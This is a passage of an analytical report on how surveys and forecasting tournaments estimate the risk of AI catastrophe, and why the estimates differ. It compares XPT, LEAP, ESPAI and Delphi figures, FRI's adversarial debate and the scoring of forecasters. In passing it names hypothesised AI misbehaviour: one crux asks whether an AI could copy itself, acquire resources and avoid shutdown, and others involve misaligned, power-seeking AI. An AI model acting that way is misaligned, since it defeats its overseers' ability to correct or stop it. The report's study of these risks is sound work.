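Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had an average above 10%. With them, every one of the 24 was still above 5%.

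In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the top figure in this table. Saeri and colleagues warn that comparison with forecasting tournaments is difficult because their own definition of a catastrophe is more lenient. The XPT required about 800 million deaths, while their definition required any one of the following: more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

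A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. One panelist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year, a rate that would total $100 billion in five years. If panelists added up losses this way, they could, without contradiction, think biased hiring software had a substantial chance of causing a "catastrophe" and no chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

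LEAP's ninth wave gives an idea of how much the threshold matters, because the same experts estimated the chance of a small disaster and a very large one. Their median for 2050 was 62% for the small one (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) and between 1% and 5% for an AI catastrophe, depending on the assumed speed of progress. Raising the threshold therefore cut the estimate by a factor of between 12 and 62.

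The five-year horizon has the opposite effect, since less can go wrong by 2030 than by 2100. The XPT's AI experts gave catastrophe a probability 34 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. But the Delphi figures can't be converted to 2100 by assuming that the same risk recurs every five years. If a 21.5% risk did recur that often, the chance of at least one such event by 2100 would be about 97%, which isn't comparable with the experts' 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

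The response scale probably raised the lowest estimates. A panelist who thought the worst case was unlikely but possible would put a few points on it, and even one point is 1%, three times the XPT experts' median for 2030. Yet ESPAI's respondents also divided 100% among five levels, and their mean for the worst level was lower than when they wrote a single number. This format may pull both very low and very high answers towards the middle. The published Delphi figures are also means, which tend to be higher than medians in surveys of AI risk.

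The 24 figures can't be added together because the risks can overlap. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 71%, but Saeri's team didn't ask for a combined probability.

The study does not appear to break down its risk estimates by discipline. About 45% of the panelists who gave an employer worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Nearly all had at least two years' experience of work on AI risk, so the panel had few, if any, outsiders for comparison. Panelists rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. Up to 125 could rate the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, but only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. The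 environmental estimate of 12% with protections therefore comes from a small group that had chosen to work on that problem. Differences between the risks in the table may partly reflect who rated them.

### The effects as factors

The table below gives each effect as the larger answer divided by the smaller. The factors in years apply only to timelines. Changing the threshold or the assumed protections changes what respondents are estimating, so a careful person should give different answers. The other changes are closer to pure wording effects, although some respondents may have taken "every occupation" to mean something different.

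| Change to the question | Respondents | Answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI advances" or "inability to control" AI | ESPAI | Median 5% or 10%; mean 16.2% or 19.4% | 2 for the median, 1.2 for the mean |
| No deadline or 100 years | ESPAI | Median 5% for both; mean 16.2% or 14.4% | 1 for the median, 1.1 for the mean |
| One probability or five outcomes | ESPAI | Median 5% for both; mean 16.2% or 9% | 1 for the median, 1.8 for the mean |
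| Every task or every occupation, chance within 20 years | ESPAI | 30% or 2% | 15 |
| Every task or every occupation, time until a 50% chance | ESPAI | 24 or 93 years | 3.9 |
| Set probabilities or set years, for HLMI | ESPAI | 17 or 34 years | 2 |
| Percentages, or odds with examples | College graduates | 2%, or one in tens of millions | Nearly 1,000,000 |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, or a tenth of humanity | LEAP experts | 62%, or 1% to 5% | 12 to 62 |
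| No new protections or pragmatic ones, for dangerous capabilities | Delphi panel | 21.5% or 12% | 1.8 |

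## Whether debate or forecasting accuracy closes the gap

The XPT's discussions were rushed and often poor, so they left open whether a better debate would have brought AI experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. It was also years before anybody could check the forecasts. FRI has since run a longer debate about AI alone, in 2023, and begun to score the XPT's short-run forecasts. If one group were mistaken about AI risk, it might move toward the other's view in the debate or prove less accurate on the short-run forecasts.

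### A debate between 22 people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group had 11 experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and by others in the effective altruism community.

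Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under machine control would not count.

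| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

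After two months of work, the concerned group's median estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. Little of that change came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the XPT's participants failed to converge because many of them had barely encountered the arguments before. That explanation fits Rosenberg and colleagues' study less well, because participants had plenty of time and the study found that each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's own first point, that survival requires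 many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is serious because someone who starts from that point needs a reason to expect survival, while most sceptics wanted a reason to expect extinction.

### Scoring the cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. FRI wanted cruxes that would mostly have answers by 2030, so that the two groups could learn something before the end of the century. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely it was to come true, and what they would then think about the chance of catastrophe. A consistent person's answers have to satisfy

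P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

where U is an existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is the crux coming true.

FRI scored the candidate questions on two measures. One, the value of information, is how far a person should expect the answer to move their own estimate. FRI compared it with the effect of an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. A question that informative can change a person's estimate considerably. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% has a crux with a 20% chance of coming true, and would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1%, with a different crux that also has a 20% chance of coming true, would rise to 3.37% if it did and drop to 0.41% if it didn't.

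The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a crux should change the gap between two people's estimates. FRI calculated it for pairs with one member from each group. The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would be the kind of demonstration that sceptics said they wanted, while years of progress without one would reassure concerned participants. On average, the crux would reduce the median pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

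The gap persists partly because two people who agree on how likely a crux is can never expect it to shrink their gap in percentage points, since each person's average future estimate has to equal their present one. Suppose a worried forecaster gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it almost none, and both think a dangerous ability has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030. The worried forecaster would go to 35% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't, while the sceptic would hardly move. Their gap would have a 60% chance of becoming 35 points and a 40% chance of becoming 10 points, which averages to the 25 points they started with.

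The expected gap can shrink only if the two sides disagree about how likely the crux is. If the sceptic gave the ability a 10% chance of appearing, an observer who put the chance at 35%, midway between the two sides, would expect the gap to fall to about 19 points. FRI made a similar point in its announcement, saying that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

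Percentage points can also hide large changes in a sceptic's estimate. A rise from 0.12% to 1.2% would be a tenfold increase, but it would close only about one point of a 20-point gap. The groups would remain far apart, but the small change in the gap is a poor guide to whether evidence could move them.

The groups' best cruxes also mostly differed. The concerned group's were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were more likely to take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence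 than to simply defer to their friends.

FRI didn't measure how the cruxes were related. If several came true together, they might shift people's estimates much more than any one would, or hardly more if they were all signs of the same underlying progress.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability given for at least one of these happening was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

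Timing was clearly part of the disagreement between the groups. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart, even though both groups were about 90% sure that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe damage.

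But FRI changed the list of harms along with the period, so we can't tell from the 30% and 40% how much of the agreement came from each change. A sceptic might expect AI to make people miserable in 2600 without expecting it to kill everyone in any century. FRI's list of the main disagreements includes several that aren't about dates: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

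Some sceptics also objected to being treated as unworried. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely from the outset. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. They expected something more intelligent than humans to be similarly bad for us. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

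Readers of the announcement argued over this last difference. One said it was a real difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasoned the same way about other subjects, since otherwise it might be special pleading for AI risk. Another thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because people who expect nothing unprecedented can point to the past, while those who expect a break with it have to explain why in several steps. A third agreed but said this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He added that an argument that hadn't persuaded good forecasters was probably not strong enough to be an exception.

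That failure should count for less than he thought, because the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions with past cases to learn from.

FRI picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the 20-point gap partly reflects that choice and doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general. People with firm views are also probably harder to persuade than most. Newcomers in the Harvard audience, by comparison, raised their estimates by an average of 12 points after about an hour. Each group had 11 people, and most of the concerned group came from a single network, so its "worldview" may describe that network as much as it describes people who worry about AI.

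### How accurate the XPT's forecasters were

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the XPT's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

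Neither experts nor superforecasters did especially well, though. The typical participant failed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. These simple forecasts did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have.

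The AI questions look different. This table gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
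| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. The four results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they aren't independent. Multiplying their ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, therefore overstates the evidence.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both AI and green technology, specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did. They were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, where change was fast,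 but less accurate on green technology, where it was slow. The AI experts' greater accuracy could mean that they understood their subject better, or only that specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they work on.

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The earlier finding was that people who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but this pattern didn't appear among people who were good at predicting real events. The test could miss a weak link, because with at most 169 participants the margin of error on such a correlation is about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. It would probably have detected a strong link.

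### Short and long timelines in 2025

The research group Epoch AI checked another set of forecasts that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most of these people had come through the newsletter and X posts of AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, and many were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% had given at least a 10% chance.

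This worried, self-selected crowd forecast AI's abilities rather well. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. It was close on a test of machine learning research, a little too high on one of programming, and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity. It did worse on revenue and public concern. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the true figure was $30.4 billion, and it expected public concern about technology to grow about three times as large as it did.

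People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 for their forecasts of AI's test results, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. The difference is negligible on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. One reason may be that long timelines don't always come from expecting slow progress on tests. Epoch AI gives the example of the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades because he thinks the tests are a poor measure of how close it is. Another reason may be that a year is too short for the two views to lead to different forecasts.

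The comparison also covers timelines rather than risk, and the group included few real sceptics. It therefore can't show whether someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% forecasts AI better or worse than someone who puts it at 20%.

### LEAP's forecasts by December 2026

Events have already outpaced several of LEAP's first forecasts, which are little more than a year old. In the summer of 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found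 with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

So AI had solved two of these problems more than four years before the end of 2030. This is evidence for the quarter of experts who had said 50% or more, and against the quarter who had said 10% or less. An answer of 20% could still have been reasonable, since things with a 20% chance do happen. The result doesn't show whether one profession forecasts better than another, or whether experts forecast better than superforecasters or the public, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that all of them had given much the same forecasts.

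In their written reasons, optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one about fluids. Pessimists tended to ignore or dismiss such announcements, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. In this case, believing the company led to better forecasts. Some pessimists gave low numbers for a different reason. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays a prize, so a panelist who thought the question depended on the award could have given 2027 almost no chance while expecting a proof quite soon.

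Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, reviewed a wider set of forecasts in October. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with those of Murphy and colleagues.

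| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Well below 23% on average in every group, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours for most forecasters, by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
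| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion, by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% for most forecasters, by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion. He also admitted his own mistakes. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI passed that score about a year early, and AI Digest's junior, self-selected crowd had predicted this months before LEAP's eminent experts gave their answers.

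If AI reaches a score four years before a 2030 forecast predicted, we know the forecast was too slow, but we can't know that a forecast was too fast until its deadline passes. A list of forecasts that AI has already overtaken will therefore always make forecasters look too cautious. Questions with deadlines in 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test, and those forecasts were also mostly too slow. But Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. These effects are closer to what economists and AI experts disagree about.

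Machine learning researchers seem to have expected slower progress in mathematics than LEAP's panel did. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, quoted by Todd, the median date among more than 1,000 researchers for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, though they answered eight months later and also counted problems solved with substantial help from AI.

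Superforecasters seem to have noticed that they were too slow. In summer 2025, their most common choice for AI's importance in 2040 was "technology of the decade". By spring 2026 it was "technology of the century", and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes their forecasts as nearly identical to the experts'. FRI hasn't published a similar before-and-after comparison for forecasts of extinction risk.

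### Short-run scores and a risk that happens at most once

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, and humanity's survival provides very little evidence about which estimate was better. In the XPT, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, and superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. Because both groups thought survival was almost certain, survival to 2030 would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1.

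Even survival to 2100 would do little to show which group was right. The experts' 3% estimate implies a 97% chance of survival, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 99.6%. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then give the superforecasters only a 50.7% chance of having been right. Survival would be stronger evidence against the concerned group in FRI's debate, who gave catastrophe a 20% chance, but it would still shift the odds against them by a factor of only about 1.25.

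Forecasters could be tested on many unlikely events instead. If 100 unrelated events each had a 0.4% chance of happening, there would be a 67% chance that none did, compared with 5% if each had a 3% chance. A few hundred such questions would show whether superforecasters are too dismissive of unprecedented events in general, or experts too easily alarmed. FRI has no test on that scale yet, and a person could be well calibrated on coups and earthquakes but still be badly wrong about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI forecasting systems. These systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary.

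More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. FRI has left open how much a good record on such questions should increase trust in someone's forecasts for 2100.

Results like these can also change risk estimates directly, even if they don't change whom people trust. LEAP's experts and the XPT's participants gave higher estimates when FRI told them to assume faster progress. But agreeing on the speed of progress would not be enough to close the gap. When superforecasters and AI experts both assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was still a sixth of the experts'.

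## How much of the spread depends on who was asked

Differences between published medians and differences between individuals need separate explanations. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, while attendees at the 2026 summit gave 25% for extinction or disempowerment. Who was asked could explain much of that gap but very little of the disagreement between any two people, because a median shows little of the variation within its group.

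No study appears to have calculated either share for AI risk. The rough calculations below are this report's own, based on the studies' published figures.

### Splitting the disagreement in two

The law of total variance divides a set of answers into spread inside groups and spread between them. FRI's study of economists used a longer version to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. For groups, the short version is enough:

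Var(X) = E[Var(X | G)] + Var(E[X | G])

X is the log odds of a person's estimate and G is the group the person belongs to. The first term is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages. The between-group share is the second term divided by the total:

between-group share = Var(E[X | G]) / Var(X)

The share of the spread that depends on who was asked is zero if every group has the same average, and 100% if the groups differ and everyone within a group gives the same answer.

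Suppose two alignment researchers answer 10% and 0.1%, and two economists answer 1% and 0.01%. On a base-10 log scale, which is close enough to log odds for probabilities this small, the answers are −1, −3, −2 and −4. The group averages are −2 and −3, so the researchers' typical estimate is ten times the economists'. The total variance is 1.25, of which 1 lies within the groups and 0.25 between them. The tenfold gap between the groups accounts for only 20% of the variance because the two people in each group differ by a factor of a hundred.

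### Individual answers in the XPT

FRI published the tournament's individual forecasts. A reader who commented on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers' account of the summit survey, gave the forecasts' 5th and 95th percentiles for AI extinction by 2100 as about 0.00009% and 37%. The upper figure is almost 400,000 times the lower one. Annual rates from the same data (0.0000012% and 0.59%) compound to these figures over 78 years, which confirms the arithmetic but not the data.

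Those percentiles leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters, because zero has no logarithm. They cover 163 superforecasters and experts in every field, less than a fifth of whom were AI experts.

The spread of estimates differed by group. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. AI experts' estimates varied less. Apart from two outliers, they ranged fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The estimates from the 15 people who studied existential risk in general were within one or two orders of magnitude of each other. AI experts disagreed more over a shorter horizon, with their estimates for extinction by 2030 covering about ten orders of magnitude.

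The between-group share of the variance is about 7%, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve in log odds and that the two groups are the same size. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart. Here they are 5.79 apart in base-10 log odds, so the standard deviation is about 1.76 and the variance about 3.10. The group medians of 0.38% and 3% are 0.91 apart, which puts each 0.455 from the midpoint. The variance between the groups is therefore 0.455², or about 0.21, which is about 7% of 3.10.

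Knowing which group a participant was in would thus help little in guessing their answer, since it would reduce the typical error by about 3%. On the same assumptions, a randomly chosen AI expert would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 65% of the time.

### How far to trust the 7%

The bell curve fits the answers poorly, because the median of all those above zero was about 1%, four orders of magnitude above the 5th percentile but only about one and a half below the 95th. Estimating the standard deviation from the upper half of the answers raises the share to about 18%, and estimating it from the lower half reduces the share to about 3%. I put more weight on the higher figure because the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million probably meant little to the people who gave those answers.

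The calculation also treats medians as if they were averages. Some superforecasters gave extremely low estimates, which pull the group's average log odds below its median, so the true gap between the averages is probably wider than 0.91. A gap of 1.5 would raise the share to 18%. For group membership to explain half the variance, the averages would have to differ by a factor of roughly 300, whereas the medians differ by a factor of eight. With the gap kept at 0.91, using the real group sizes (88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts) lowers the share to about 5%.

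FRI also showed all participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Some participants may have stayed close to that number, and the AI experts' first median, 6%, is consistent with this. If so, the list made participants' answers more similar, yet they still covered more than five orders of magnitude.

### Groups formed by opinion

The 7% applies only to these two groups, because the share depends on how the groups are defined. Summit attendees disagreed among themselves much less than XPT participants did. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, a third of the XPT's. In a comparison of equal numbers of summit attendees and XPT superforecasters, group membership would explain more than a third of the variance, partly because the two groups answered different questions.

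Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* is an extreme case because the organisers chose participants who disagreed. The concerned group's final estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which are 2.3 orders of magnitude apart in odds. The difference between the groups would account for about a third of the spread if estimates within each group varied as much as those of the XPT's participants, and about four-fifths if they varied as little as those of the summit's attendees.

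An existential risk summit also sorts people by opinion, though less deliberately, as its organisers acknowledge.

### Disagreement inside one group

Some of the widest disagreements are between people with the same training. Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun are both computer scientists, but Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero.

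The Delphi panel's answers suggest that such disagreements are concentrated on the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts' median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but that the experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic level was. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks such as cybercrime, which has a record of past cases to draw on.

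Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why opinions in the XPT stayed apart. If participants had weighed the evidence methodically, four months of discussion should have moved them more. The results fit better with participants looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and doing so more freely as the risk of being proved wrong fell. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This may explain why the disagreement lasted, but it doesn't explain why some computer scientists started out worried and others didn't.

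Group membership explains even less of the spread in forecasts of AI progress. In LEAP, the expert forecast faster progress than the superforecaster in about 55% of random pairs. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, differences between the groups account for about 1% of the spread. The 51% that Murphy and colleagues attributed to disagreement is a different measure, because it compares individuals regardless of group.

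### AI specialists from different sources

Taking a group's median removes most of this individual variation, so recruitment and discipline can explain a much larger share of the differences between medians than of those between individual answers. A table of discipline by recruitment method would separate the two factors if every cell had an estimate from the same question, but the published figures fill only some of the cells.

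| Field | Lists of authors or prominent people | Advertisements and professional contacts | Guest list of an existential risk summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | ESPAI: 5%, extinction or disempowerment | XPT's AI experts: 3%, extinction | Summit: 25%, extinction or disempowerment from any cause |
| Economics or policy | LEAP: not published separately | No estimate | Not published separately |
| Several fields together | LEAP: 2% to 10%, catastrophe | All XPT experts: 6%, extinction from any cause | No separate estimate |

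The first row compares groups in fields close to AI that were recruited in different ways. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% and ESPAI's conference authors gave 5%, but ESPAI asked a broader question, so recruitment isn't needed to explain the difference. The summit attendees gave 25%, which is about 11 times the XPT experts' figure in odds. Some attendees work on governance or other risks, so discipline also varies somewhat across the row.

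Older surveys compared groups recruited from different sources within AI by giving them the same questionnaire. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked four groups to assume that human-level machine intelligence existed and estimate how likely it was to be followed by machines that greatly surpass people in most professions.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
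| Attendees at conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |

A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, and a 50% chance means even odds. The odds from the AGI conferences and the citation list therefore differ by 0.95 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT. On existential catastrophe, the survey's theoretical groups gave around 20% and its technical groups around 7%, a gap of about 0.5 orders of magnitude. The theoretical groups included philosophers, so some of that gap could still be due to discipline.

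*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. ICML and IJCAI were large general conferences, while HLAI was about human-level AI. The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. HLAI attendees expected advanced AI sooner and were less uncertain about it. The survey didn't measure extinction risk, but its results are a reason not to treat the attendees of any one event as representative of AI experts in general.

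### Prominent experts and XPT experts

The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts, whom FRI chose mainly for their prominence, gave 2% if AI progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

The two ends of LEAP's range can't be compared directly with the 12% because the years and conditions differ. If a LEAP panelist gave slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and put the chance of catastrophe after moderate progress at 5%, their overall estimate would also be about 5%. All four of these inputs are guesses. On that estimate, the odds implied by the XPT experts' 12% would be about 2.6 times as high, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude.

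Recruitment could plausibly explain that difference. Ties to effective altruism were much more common among the XPT's experts than in LEAP's weighted panel, although the two studies defined such ties differently. But LEAP also included economists and policy researchers, and its members answered almost four years later, which could also explain the difference. The XPT experts' 0.35% for 2030 lies between LEAP's 0.08% and 1%, so the two groups may not differ for that year.

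AGI timelines show a clearer contrast. The summit's median date was 2033, and Forecasting Research Institute reports 2050 for LEAP's experts a few months later. The definitions don't obviously explain why the summit's date was earlier. The summit's definition included physical jobs, and one attendee said that excluding them would make the date one to three years earlier. LEAP's definition excluded physical work but was stricter in other respects. Commenters on the summit survey disagreed about why its results differed from ESPAI's. One thought the difference came mostly from the people surveyed, and another pointed to the change from automating "all" work to automating 90% of it.

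### Different professions from similar lists

Comparing disciplines within the table's first column would hold recruitment roughly constant, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's catastrophe forecasts doesn't break them down by profession. Discipline could therefore have almost no effect on risk estimates, as with forecasts of AI progress, or it could have a large one.

National security specialists are a partial exception to the shortage of risk estimates from other professions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more. The median estimate must therefore have been below 5%, even though that death toll is far short of extinction. Yet the respondents' median best guess for AGI was 2032, a year earlier than the summit's,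 and a third expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years.

This group and the summit group shared a timeline but apparently differed in how alarmed they were about mass death. The difference could come from professional training, since people who study wars may doubt that a loss of control would kill millions. It could equally come from recruitment, since neither group was a random sample of its field.

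### The mix of people on a panel

A headline figure for "experts" depends on how many of each kind of expert are on the panel. The summit's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% can illustrate this, although the two groups were asked different questions and the results are not meant as estimates of risk. The middle column below shows the average of the two figures in log odds, weighted by each group's share of the panel and converted back to a probability. The last column shows the direct average of the percentages.

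| Share of specialists on the panel | Average of log odds | Average of percentages |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Half | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Three-quarters | 9.8% | 18.8% |

Raising the specialists' share of a panel from a quarter to three-quarters multiplies the log-odds average by about eight, even if no panelist changes their estimate. That is roughly the ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the XPT. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal numbers of each group, one method gives 3.4% and the other gives almost four times as much.

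The mix matters much less when the groups are close together, as industry and academic researchers were in ESPAI.

### Dividing the gap between medians

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the summit's 25% differ by 1.94 orders of magnitude in odds. The XPT's AI experts, at 3%, are about halfway between them on that scale. They are a useful comparison for both groups because they answered the same question as the superforecasters at the same time and worked in roughly the same field as many summit attendees.

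The step from 3% to 25% covers 1.03 orders of magnitude and includes a change of question, so the summit's 25% needs adjusting to be more comparable. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the attendees' total risk, the share LEAP's experts gave it under rapid progress, the figure falls to about 17%. If half of that is disempowerment that people survive, the figure for AI extinction is about 8%. The second assumption is a guess, since attendees weren't asked to divide their estimates. ESPAI's experiment suggests that the deadline needs little or no adjustment, and there is no clear sign that risk estimates rose between 2022 and 2026.

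| Part of the gap | Orders of magnitude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the questions | 0.2 to 0.6 | 11% to 29% |
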